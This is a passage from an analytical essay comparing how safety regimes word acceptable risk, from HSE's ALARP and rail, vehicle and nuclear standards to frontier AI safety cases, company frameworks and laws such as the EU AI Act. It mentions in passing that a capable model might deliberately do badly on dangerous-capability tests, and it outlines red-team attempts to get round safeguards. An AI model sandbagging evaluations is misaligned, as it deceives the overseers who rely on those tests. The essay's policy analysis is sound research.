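| Tolerable and ALARP | HSE's tolerability framework; Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Is the risk below the upper limit, and would any further measure cost grossly more than it is worth? | The duty holder, subject to the regulator and the courts | No, at 25 times its benefit |
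| As far as possible | EU medical device regulation of 2017 | Can the risk be lower without harming the benefit-risk ratio? | The manufacturer, usually with a notified body's review | Yes on the wording; perhaps not if the state of the art is one valve |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | ISO 26262 | Does the design meet the requirements for its integrity level? | The vehicle maker and its suppliers, with independent review | No, if it meets the level D requirements |
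| At least as good overall | EN 50126 (French principle) | Is the total risk no higher than that of an equivalent system? | The railway company, with independent assessment | No, if the previous model is the comparison |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | EN 50126 (German principle) | Does the system add less than 1 in 100,000 a year to a person's risk of death? | The railway company, with independent assessment | No, if other faults stay within the allowance |
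| Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Atomic Energy Act 1954 and NRC rules | Is protection adequate, whatever that costs? If so, is any extra worth its cost? | The NRC, subject to the courts | Only if the regulator finds one valve inadequate |

### Quoting a conclusion under another formula

Suppose the company knows of a second valve that would almost eliminate one cause of death, but left it out of the ventilator because of the cost. Its British safety case concludes that the ventilator's risks are "tolerable and ALARP", and a European brochure turns this into "risks reduced as far as possible". A doctor who reads the brochure would wrongly assume that nothing more could be done to protect the patient.

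The opposite substitution can be unjustified even though the European formula is stricter on paper. If the company stopped at one valve because the standard required no more, its file may not list further measures or give reasons for rejecting them. Unless the standard counts as relevant good practice for this ventilator, the company has not yet searched for further measures, as an ALARP claim implies it has.

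A risk that passes the German railway test is not necessarily ALARP, because it can pass while a cheap improvement is still available. A finding of adequate protection does not show that all cheap improvements have been made either, even for a plant that complies with every NRC regulation.

Readers can also miss the scope of a claim. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. If a car's camera works as intended but misidentifies a white lorry as sky, the hazard falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. An engineer can therefore truthfully claim the absence of unreasonable risk under ISO 26262 for a braking system that does not detect the lorry. A reader who takes that claim to mean that the car's risks are tolerable and ALARP would be relying on an assessment that did not cover this hazard.

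The ventilator company could avoid most of these misunderstandings by reporting the facts along with its conclusion: the remaining risk is about 1 in 200,000 a year, a second valve would remove nearly all of it, and the company decided against the valve because it would add £2,500 to the price. A regulator in another country could then apply its own test.

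## How frontier AI developers and laws word risk acceptance

The ventilator company can take the wording of its conclusion from a law or a standard. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, had no such wording when safety cases reached their field in 2024. They worried mainly that a user might learn from a model how to make a biological weapon or attack a power network, and that a model might act against its developer's wishes. Researchers, companies and governments each wrote their own phrase for when such a risk is low enough.

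### The first proposals

In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that a developer should argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a particular setting. A catastrophe counts as "unlikely" if the developer shows that its estimated probability during the "deployment window", the period for which deployment is permitted, is below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%".

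Anyone who uses this claim must specify how severe an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The length of the window matters as much. A limit of 0.1 per cent allows a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year if the window is a year, but about 1 in 84 a year if the window is a month and the developer renews the permission every month. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues want lower limits for worse outcomes, so that regulators would tolerate far less risk of humanity losing control altogether than of an accident with 10 to 100 deaths.

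The claim covers everything the developer deploys together, including all copies of the models, the software around them and the staff who monitor them. This prevents the developer from comparing each hazard separately with a limit meant for the total risk. The developer still divides the claim into smaller ones, for instance that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will stay on the company's servers. It must also consider catastrophes that several systems could cause together, such as many copies of a model launching cyberattacks at once.

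*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) suggests the objective that the system "does not pose unacceptable risk in the deployment context". Its example defines an unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more a year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Over a one-year window, this is 10,000 times stricter than 0.1 per cent, for events of roughly the same size. Both figures are illustrations, given without the kind of reasons HSE gave for its limits, so a developer that copied either one would still have to explain why it is acceptable.

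Buhl and colleagues treated "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Regulators usually set the safety objective in other industries, but if an AI developer sets its own, Buhl and colleagues wanted the safety case's reviewers to assess that choice as well as the argument. They expected early safety cases to word the objective broadly, without figures, or to use a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability) in place of a measurement of risk. They warned that if a developer shows that it followed its own safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them), it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

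Safety engineers at York objected to the missing context. Habli and colleagues point out that this work examines what a model can do, apart from any specific place of use. An aircraft's safety case names the operation and the environment, but a chatbot's may have to cover whatever anyone with an account decides to ask. Feakins and colleagues complain that the proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model and have little to say about how the developer built it. (OpenAI has since taken up safety cases for training, in a post of September 2026.)

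In their example, Feakins and colleagues use the top-level goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Read literally, this is a stronger claim than either of the 2024 proposals, because it does not allow even a small chance of catastrophe. They accept elsewhere that some risk always remains and that somebody has to decide whether to tolerate it, so the goal needs a context note stating a level of risk.

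### "No unacceptable cyber risk"

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, began research on safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as an argument that a system "is safe within a particular training or deployment context". This definition includes training, which the other definitions tend to leave out, but does not mention a level of risk. AISI later listed how to specify the top-level claim among the things it did not yet know.

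Its first detailed template shows the difficulty. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote it with Institute staff for a model that is not good enough at hacking to be dangerous. The objective is that "there is no unacceptable cyber risk". The developer supports it in stages:

1. Experts describe the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker, by naming the attacker, the method and the target. In one example, a person with some technical skill but no security training looks for weaknesses in the computers that run essential services.
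2. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for that work, such as finding planted flaws in a program.
3. It tests whether the model would let this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", defined as somebody with one to three years' professional experience.

If the model fails the tests, and the tests are good, the developer has shown that the model lacks a capability but has not measured a risk. The step from "the model cannot raise a novice to the level of an apprentice" to "there is no unacceptable cyber risk" depends on a judgement that anything less than an apprentice's help would be acceptable, and the test results cannot support that judgement.

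Goemans and colleagues define more than two dozen terms, including "soft target" and "spear phishing campaign", but not "unacceptable". They consider the acceptable level of risk a question of values that has to take account of the benefits of AI, and they openly assume that somebody else has already answered it. They also assume that risks which are acceptable individually remain acceptable when added together. To assess the combined risk, they expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments.

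They deliberately chose wording without a number. They argued that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, so attaching test results to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. They admitted that their wording leaves "significant room for interpretation".

An argument from inability works only while the model lacks dangerous capabilities. By May 2025, Anthropic had released a model with stronger safeguards because the model might be able to give dangerous help, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to its own "high" risk threshold. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards work, which makes it harder to avoid saying how much risk remains.

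### Harm above a threshold, or harm added above a threshold

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such an argument, also with Institute staff. Its top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not cause large-scale harm "above some threshold T in expectation", meaning that each harm is weighted by its probability. The paper leaves T for the developer to set, and the developer can measure harm in deaths a year or in money.

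To compare the risk with T, the developer first pays a red team to try to get round the safeguards and extract answers to a list of harmful requests. It records how many requests each person gets answered and how long that takes, and adds the time a real user would lose to account bans. Experts then estimate how long an inexperienced attacker would be willing to keep trying, and how likely the attack would be to succeed with that much help. The developer combines these estimates to calculate the expected harm. It does not release the assistant if the figure is above T, and after release it must improve the safeguards or restrict access before the figure reaches T.

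Measuring risk as expected harm loses a distinction that HSE thought important. A 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death both equal 0.0001 expected deaths. A limit in Buhl and colleagues' form would cover only the first.

The claim also appears in two versions. In the first, the assistant does not *pose* risk above T. In the second, which appears in the outline of the argument, it does not *increase* risk above T. The calculation gives the increase, because its last step subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. Suppose attackers with textbooks and search engines already cause 2 expected deaths a year, the assistant would raise this to 2.4, and T is 1. The total is above T, but the increase of 0.4 is well below it.

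The second version is fair to the developer because it leaves out risk from sources the developer did not create, such as textbooks. But it also treats competitors' models as background risk. If a rival already sells an equally capable assistant with no safeguards, attackers can use that one, and the risk without the developer's assistant might be 12 expected deaths a year. Removing the developer's safeguards would then add very little risk. Two companies could each release an unsafe model and truthfully report a small increase in risk, because each counts the other's model as background.

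The proposals differ in what they ask a developer to show:

| Proposal | What the developer concludes | Level of risk | Is "acceptable" defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024 | A catastrophe is unlikely during the deployment window | 0.1%, as an example | By the figure, once somebody sets it |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | The system does not pose unacceptable risk | 1 in 10 million a year of 1,000 or more deaths, as an example | By the figure, once somebody sets it |
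| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | There is no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model lacks the capability | None | No, somebody else decides |
| Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025 | Expected harm, or added harm, is not above T | T, left blank | By T, once the developer sets it |
| Feakins and colleagues, 2026 | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact | None | No |

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest to the British formula. Its safety cases are meant to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The phrase resembles "tolerable", but it describes only the level of risk and doesn't include HSE's conditions for calling a risk tolerable.

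### What the companies promise

The companies' frameworks mostly state what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, and use an adjective to describe what the safeguards must achieve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each chose a different adjective.

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an "affirmative case", which resembles a safety case, for any model that could do much of the company's AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had "mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to accept the case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults the policy for not indicating what levels are acceptable, without which nobody can tell whether a case has succeeded.

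The same evaluation points to a clause about competitors in Anthropic's policy. If another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the ground that this would increase the total risk only slightly. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share.

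That version also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version, in force since February 2026, drops this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore pause over a model in one year but not over the same model with the same safeguards in the next, depending on how far behind the other companies were.

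Anthropic now also publishes a conclusion about individual models. It described the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026 and the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" in September. Its earlier pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, called the risk "very low" but not completely negligible. In that report, Anthropic defined the event with some care, as the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but gave its likelihood only in words.

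The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field is released. At the next level, "Critical", a model needs them during development too. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not say how improbable that harm must be for the risk to be sufficiently minimized. Minimizing a risk would ordinarily mean making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards have reached that point, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

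OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the change and judging that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The second condition again limits only the increase in risk, so it becomes easier to meet as competitors become more careless.

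Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company makes it generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case "adequate". The word describes the safety case rather than the risk. A body could find a safety case adequate because the risk is low, or because the safety case describes a high risk properly and gives good reasons for taking it. When the company announced the next version of the framework in September 2025, it spoke of reducing risks to "manageable levels". That phrase does describe the risk, but a manageable risk can still be large.

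None of these passages mentions what a safeguard costs, but a developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can still decide that the risk is already "acceptable" or "sufficiently" small without it. A reader would not learn that cost had influenced the decision.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed frameworks from five companies, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable or set out a plan for estimating it. All three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and they expect that an honest estimate would show the companies ought to stop. Readers who doubt that prediction can still check the frameworks for these omissions.

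Collman and colleagues also noticed how the companies write about their own judgements. Where Anthropic called a set of safeguards "appropriate for all of our current models", they add the words "we believe". They also found an old gap in the scope of Anthropic's claim. Anthropic promised a compelling case that none of the threats it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough.

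### "Intolerable", "acceptable" and "unreasonable" in official texts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

"Intolerable" is HSE's old word for a risk above the upper limit, which HSE set for everyone. At Seoul, each company agreed to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" that might include its government, and to explain how it had set it. A company that keeps a risk below its threshold can say that the risk is not intolerable, but that alone does not make the risk tolerable in HSE's full sense.

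The EU's AI Act uses the word "acceptable". Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in machinery. The provider must take measures so that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, and in most cases the provider makes that judgment.

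The wording of the accompanying duty changed during the legislative process. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as possible", the phrase that caused so much trouble for makers of medical devices. The final text requires this "as far as technically feasible". The new phrase makes clear that providers do not have to do what engineers do not know how to do, but it makes it harder to say whether they can refuse a safeguard because of its cost, since a ruinously expensive safeguard may still be technically feasible. Article 9 does limit the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or information, and a provider that wanted to refuse an expensive safeguard would probably rely on that word.

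A frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system under the Act. Its developer has a separate duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and can show that it complies by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code asks more of the word "acceptable" than any company framework did at the time. For each risk, the developer has to:

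- define measurable tiers, based at least on what the model can do, including one tier that the model has not reached, or use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk;
- describe how it will use them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable;
- justify why deciding in this way ensures that the risks really are acceptable;
- leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for changes after release.

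Under the code, a developer may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The third item requires the developer to show that its criteria lead to acceptable risk, which is nearly what Buhl and colleagues demanded of safety cases. This requirement is circular, because the code defines acceptable risk only as risk that meets the developer's criteria. The developer therefore has to justify its criteria by something outside the code, such as the limits in another industry or the views of the people at risk. A developer could satisfy the code with tiers based entirely on capability and never state a probability.

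New York's legislature used a third adjective, "unreasonable". The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant, roughly, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. American judges use "unreasonable" in negligence cases to compare the danger with the burden of avoiding it. The bill would have brought that comparison into the test, and a court, not the company, would have made the final decision.

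The prohibition appears to have been dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments are modelled on a Californian law from the same year. Under that model, a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and report serious incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk but sets no limit on how much of it is acceptable, so a developer that follows a lax framework may be in a safer legal position than one that sometimes breaks a strict one.

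Companies mostly describe risks as "acceptable" and refer to their own frameworks. The laws require these frameworks but mostly leave companies to decide what "acceptable" means in them.

### What readers take "very low" to mean

A word can still be informative if everyone understands it in roughly the same way. Researchers have tested whether people do for other kinds of forecast, and the results are discouraging.

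Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote estimates for the Central Intelligence Agency, found in 1951 that experts could agree on a phrase and mean different odds by it. His staff had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had spent weeks on the text together and agreed the sentence with him, but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

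The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a probability range to each of its likelihood terms. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 10 per cent or less. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) had volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities they were meant to convey. The estimates varied widely, and many fell outside the official ranges even when readers could look the ranges up in a table. The estimates matched the official ranges better when the range was printed beside the term in the sentence.

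Budescu and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages, publishing the results in 2014. Nearly everywhere, readers interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the probability scale than intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. As before, adding the numbers brought readers' estimates closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart.

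Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) found a similar result in medicine, for a side effect that really is rare, when they told patients about the risks of a cholesterol drug. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect put their own chance of it at 18 per cent on average. Those who read the figure, 0.04 per cent, put it at about 2 per cent, which was still far too high.

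If readers treat "very low" in the same way, some will think it means a few per cent and be more alarmed than Anthropic intends. Others, who know the figures used in nuclear safety, may think of 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill 1,000 people, a 2 per cent chance means 20 expected deaths, while a 1 in a million chance means 0.001.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to how people read AI risk reports. Most of the volunteers were members of the public, whereas the readers of a risk report include regulators and specialists, although the example of Kent's colleagues suggests that expertise helps little. A scale from 0 to 100 per cent also makes it hard to express a chance of 1 in 10 million, so the way researchers ask may cause some of the movement towards the middle. The IPCC's vocabulary is too coarse at the low end for these reports to use. Its lowest term, "exceptionally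 unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 per cent, so it would describe both the 0.1 per cent in the first AI proposal and the 1 in 10 million in the second.

Anthropic described the risk as "very low" in July and "low" in September. On a published scale, that change would mean the risk had crossed a known boundary. Without one, readers can tell which model Anthropic considers riskier, but not whether the risk has risen by a tenth or a hundredfold. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the newer model is more dangerous or has become less sure of its evidence. The IPCC uses separate terms for likelihood and confidence, so it can report a change in one without implying a change in the other.

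Goemans and colleagues would reply that a number is worse if nobody can support it, while Collman and colleagues would have companies publish even a guess and correct it later. The two positions are closer than they look, because the estimate of the risk is a different number from the limit above which the company would not release the model. The estimate may be too uncertain to defend, but a company can decide its limit without measuring anything. It could write that "very low" means a chance below 1 in 10,000 before the next report, and that it believes with moderate confidence that this model is below that limit. An outside reviewer could then challenge the limit, the claim that the model is below it, or the stated confidence.

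## Whether "tolerable" and ALARP can be applied to frontier AI

A developer that states a limit and claims to be below it still has to explain why it stopped adding safeguards where it did. A British company would answer that the remaining risk is ALARP, and some writers think AI developers could do the same. The argument has four premises:

1. A frontier model can cause serious harm, so it belongs with the systems that safety engineers already deal with.
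2. Some risk will remain whatever the developer does, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it.
3. That decision should openly take account of what further safeguards would cost.
4. The developer can learn enough about the risks and the safeguards to make the comparison.

Feakins and colleagues supply the first two. They define a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people or significantly damage property or the environment, and think frontier AI fits this definition in some uses.

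They illustrate the second premise with a model that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its training data are too vast for the developer to remove every relevant fact, so the developer uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. A "risk owner" at the company then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

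Oddly, the risk that the owner accepts at the end of the example is that the training has made the model more inclined to flatter its users. Feakins and colleagues don't estimate the remaining weapons risk or explain why the developer may stop after two methods. An ALARP argument would have to justify stopping there.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued for the third premise while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They were writing about high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than frontier models. A developer can always add another safeguard, so it has to stop somewhere. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought a law that ignored cost would encourage companies to hide their reasons for stopping. They preferred negligence law's approach, which compares the likelihood and severity of harm with the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. For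 example, driving at 5 km an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars of little use.

They suggested ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's and the Parliament's proposed wordings. They considered it compatible with Europe's precautionary approach because it lets a company refuse only grossly disproportionate measures. They also thought it suited AI, whose worst outcomes are improbable but very grave, because some regulators require greater disproportion to justify refusing a measure when the risk is higher. The legislators chose "as far as technically feasible" instead.

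The last of these reasons works only if the disproportion factor rises with the severity of the accident. If a model had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone this year, each person's own risk would be 1 in 10 million. HSE would class that as broadly acceptable, and its inspectors would start from the lowest factor.

### A model that reads X-rays of welds

The fourth premise holds for some AI systems. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, work through a model that sorts X-ray images of welds into four classes: sound, cracked, porous, and "lack of penetration", which means that weld metal is missing. Three of the five authors have posts at HSE. They measure the risk of using the model by its expected cost. For a weld in a given condition, this is the sum, over the four possible answers, of

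chance that the model gives that answer × cost of what the operator then does

Di Francesco and colleagues tested the model on 246 images of welds whose true condition they knew. It passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. It recognised all 60 welds with missing metal, but their statistical method in effect adds one imaginary result to each class, so the estimated chance of passing such a weld as sound is 1 in 64, not zero. Under their assumptions, leaving such a weld unrepaired costs about £97,500 on average, so this chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each one.

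They then compare three ways of working. An inspector can examine every image, at £350 each. The model can classify the images alone, or an inspector can also check every image it classifies as showing cracks or missing metal. They assume the inspector never makes a mistake, to make the comparison as unfavourable to the model as possible.

| True condition of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Model, with checks |
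|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Metal missing | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The best choice depends on how many welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the model with checks is cheapest once about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate that further testing of the model would be worth at most £5,107 for a project with 100 images of welds with missing metal. They consider the risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. That amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, and British regulators are usually stricter.

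The factor could change the decision. On their figures, if 90 per cent of 1,000 welds are sound, using the inspector for every image costs about £290,000 more in inspection and repairs than using the model with checks. It prevents failures valued at about £180,000, from about seven defective welds that the model would pass as sound. At a factor of 1, the operator may switch to the model. If those failures would injure people, a factor of 3 would require it to keep the inspector.

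Di Francesco and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever models inform high-consequence decisions. It works for welds because the model has only four possible answers, the operator knows how to respond to each, and the testers know the true condition of every test weld. A frontier model can give any answer to anyone, and nobody has a collection of past AI catastrophes to test it on. For the welds, sixty faultless tests left a 1 in 64 chance of a particular mistake, and reducing that to 1 in a million by the same method would take about a million faultless tests. Collman and colleagues also warn that a highly capable model may deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, a problem that does not arise with welds.

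A hospital that used a frontier model only to sort X-rays could still make this kind of ALARP argument for that use, but the model's developer has the harder task of making one for the risk of catastrophe.

### Eight billion people

Feakins and colleagues write that if a model might end humanity, the severity of that outcome "would appear to be infinite". Multiplying that severity by even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, which no developer could accept. Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases the problem, because the risk owner may deploy the model once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

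If the severity is infinite, ALARP makes the problem worse. Any safeguard that lowers the probability at all has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost is disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every such safeguard, including not releasing the model.

A finite figure helps less than one might expect. Suppose the developer counts only the 8 billion people now alive, at £2 million per death. Reducing the chance of killing them all by 1 in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths:

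8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × £2 million = £16 billion

At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must be ready to spend £160 billion on that reduction. If delaying the release by a month would cost £5 billion in lost income, the developer would have to delay for any reduction in the chance of catastrophe greater than about 1 in 32 million. Under ALARP, a developer could therefore rarely justify stopping its efforts to reduce a risk this severe.

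The money value is also doubtful. It leaves out future generations, and how to value them is one of the difficult judgements that Koessler and colleagues say anyone setting a limit has to make. Yet even without them, the total is more than anyone could pay for safety. Officials use about £2 million per death for ordinary accidents, and multiplying that by 8 billion people gives well over a hundred times what the world produces in a year.

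The probability is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a safeguard costs £500 million and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

| Chance of catastrophe without the safeguard | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Decision at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 million | £80 trillion | 0.000006 | Adopt |
| 1 in 1 million | 4,000 | £8 billion | 0.06 | Adopt |
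| 1 in 1 billion | 4 | £8 million | 62.5 | May refuse |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.004 | £8,000 | 62,500 | May refuse |

The decision changes at about 1 in 160 million. The cold store's engineers had a similar problem, but their estimate was uncertain by a factor of about ten either way. Estimates for AI differ by far more. Collman and colleagues think disasters on the scale of extinction are very likely, while many others think the chance is tiny. Koessler and colleagues explain that there are few past incidents, so estimates depend mostly on modelling and expert judgement. A developer that wanted to keep its £500 million could choose an estimate of 1 in a billion, which no test result would prove wrong.

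The suggestion that ALARP helps is better read as a claim about choosing safeguards. A developer could follow HSE's advice for very uncertain figures and adopt the safeguards that look reasonable at first sight, listing every one it knows of and explaining each one it rejects. It could then notice that it had left out a cheap and effective safeguard without knowing the probability of extinction. This is a good reason to use ALARP, but following it doesn't establish that the model is safe enough to release.

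Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers must decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but they don't use an upper limit to answer the problem of infinite severity. An upper limit, which the British framework has, is the more natural answer, provided somebody can set one.

### No agreed limit

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use such a limit, which they call a risk threshold. In the first, the developer estimates the risk from a model and adds safeguards until the estimate is below the limit. In the second, the limit helps the developer to choose its capability thresholds:

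1. Somebody sets a limit, for example on the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a given number of people.
2. The developer maps the routes by which a model could contribute to such an attack.
3. It works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back below it.
4. Its staff then test each new model for that level of capability, which is easier to measure than risk.

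They mainly recommend the second use. In both cases they want the limit to inform the decision without determining it, at least until estimates improve. A company that exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests, so the limit would be much weaker than HSE's upper limit.

Setting the limit in advance prevents the company from looking at its estimate first and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. The company could still produce an estimate low enough to meet the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate assessors different stages of a biological attack, such as having the idea, acquiring the organism and releasing the weapon, so that no single assessor controls the result.

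One paper found that most regulators choose a limit by copying one from another industry. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, and copying that figure for AI would be a serious mistake. A model with a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone each year would meet that limit, although the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

Limits on accidents that kill many people are a better starting point, but one survey found that the limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. None was designed for the death of everyone. Extending HSE's line for chemical sites that far would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit would be stricter still, because it falls with the square of the number of deaths, and nobody could show that a frontier model met either limit.

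A regulator could instead compare harms with benefits. Shipping regulators have done this, using aviation as a model and company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

All three later suggested, with Buhl, an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year for events with at least 1,000 deaths. This is ten times stricter than the most lenient limit in the survey and 10,000 times more lenient than the strictest. It applies to each system separately, so if ten developers each ran four systems at the limit, the total risk could be as high as 1 in 250,000 a year. American space regulators replaced their three separate limits for a rocket launch, on debris, toxic gas and blast, with one limit on the total risk. A regulator could likewise set one limit for all frontier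 models, but would then have to divide the allowance among competing companies.

Nobody has agreed on a limit, and experts alone cannot produce one. Even so, companies already choose a level of risk each time they release a model, without telling anyone what it is. HSE's limits also rested on thin evidence, but HSE published them with its reasons, so others could object.

### No settled good practice

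Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no established regulations or standards from which a developer could work out its safety requirements. Without good practice to follow, the developer would have to argue from first principles. For catastrophic risks, that argument would again depend on a probability that nobody knows, as in the example of the £500 million safeguard.

Developers could build up good practice over time. Feakins and colleagues propose industry standards for the separate hazards that the companies' frameworks cover, similar to the safety integrity levels used for cars. They admit that engineers have long had reservations about those levels.

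The largest companies could set the standard to suit themselves. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They report that its reason was purely commercial, to keep OpenAI from outcompeting it. If good practice meant whatever the leading companies do, a decision like this could lower the standard for everyone. Someone independent of the developers would have to decide which practices are good enough, as HSE does in Britain.

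Good practice would also have to cover all of development. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. Similarly, a developer may be able to remove some dangerous material from the training data, but only before training the model. A developer that begins its ALARP argument just before release would compare one filter with another and miss this option.

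### People who never agreed to the risk

The neighbour across the road from the cold store did not agree to the ammonia either, but Parliament and the upper limit give him some protection. The people at risk from frontier AI live everywhere, and most have less protection. American nuclear regulators set one limit for people within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to have no geographic boundary, since companies offer their models worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. But no parliament represents everyone in the world, so if Britain set a limit, a farmer in Kenya would bear some of the risk it allowed without having had a vote.

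Fraser and Bello y Villarino want affected groups to contribute to decisions on acceptable risk, and a politically legitimate regulator to guide those decisions. They report that civil society groups often lack the money to help write standards, and that some standards bodies' rules exclude them or give them little influence. Funding would help European groups but would do little for people outside Europe, such as the Kenyan farmer.

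The objection that people exposed to the risk never agreed to it is stronger against "tolerable" than against ALARP. An AI developer cannot honestly claim to know what the whole world is willing to live with, but it can still have a duty to reduce the risk to those people. Their lack of consent is, if anything, a reason to make that duty stricter.

### Costs that only the developer knows

The company that would pay for a safeguard also judges whether it costs too much. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this a strong objection, because commercial developers have an interest in resolving every uncertainty in whichever way saves them money.

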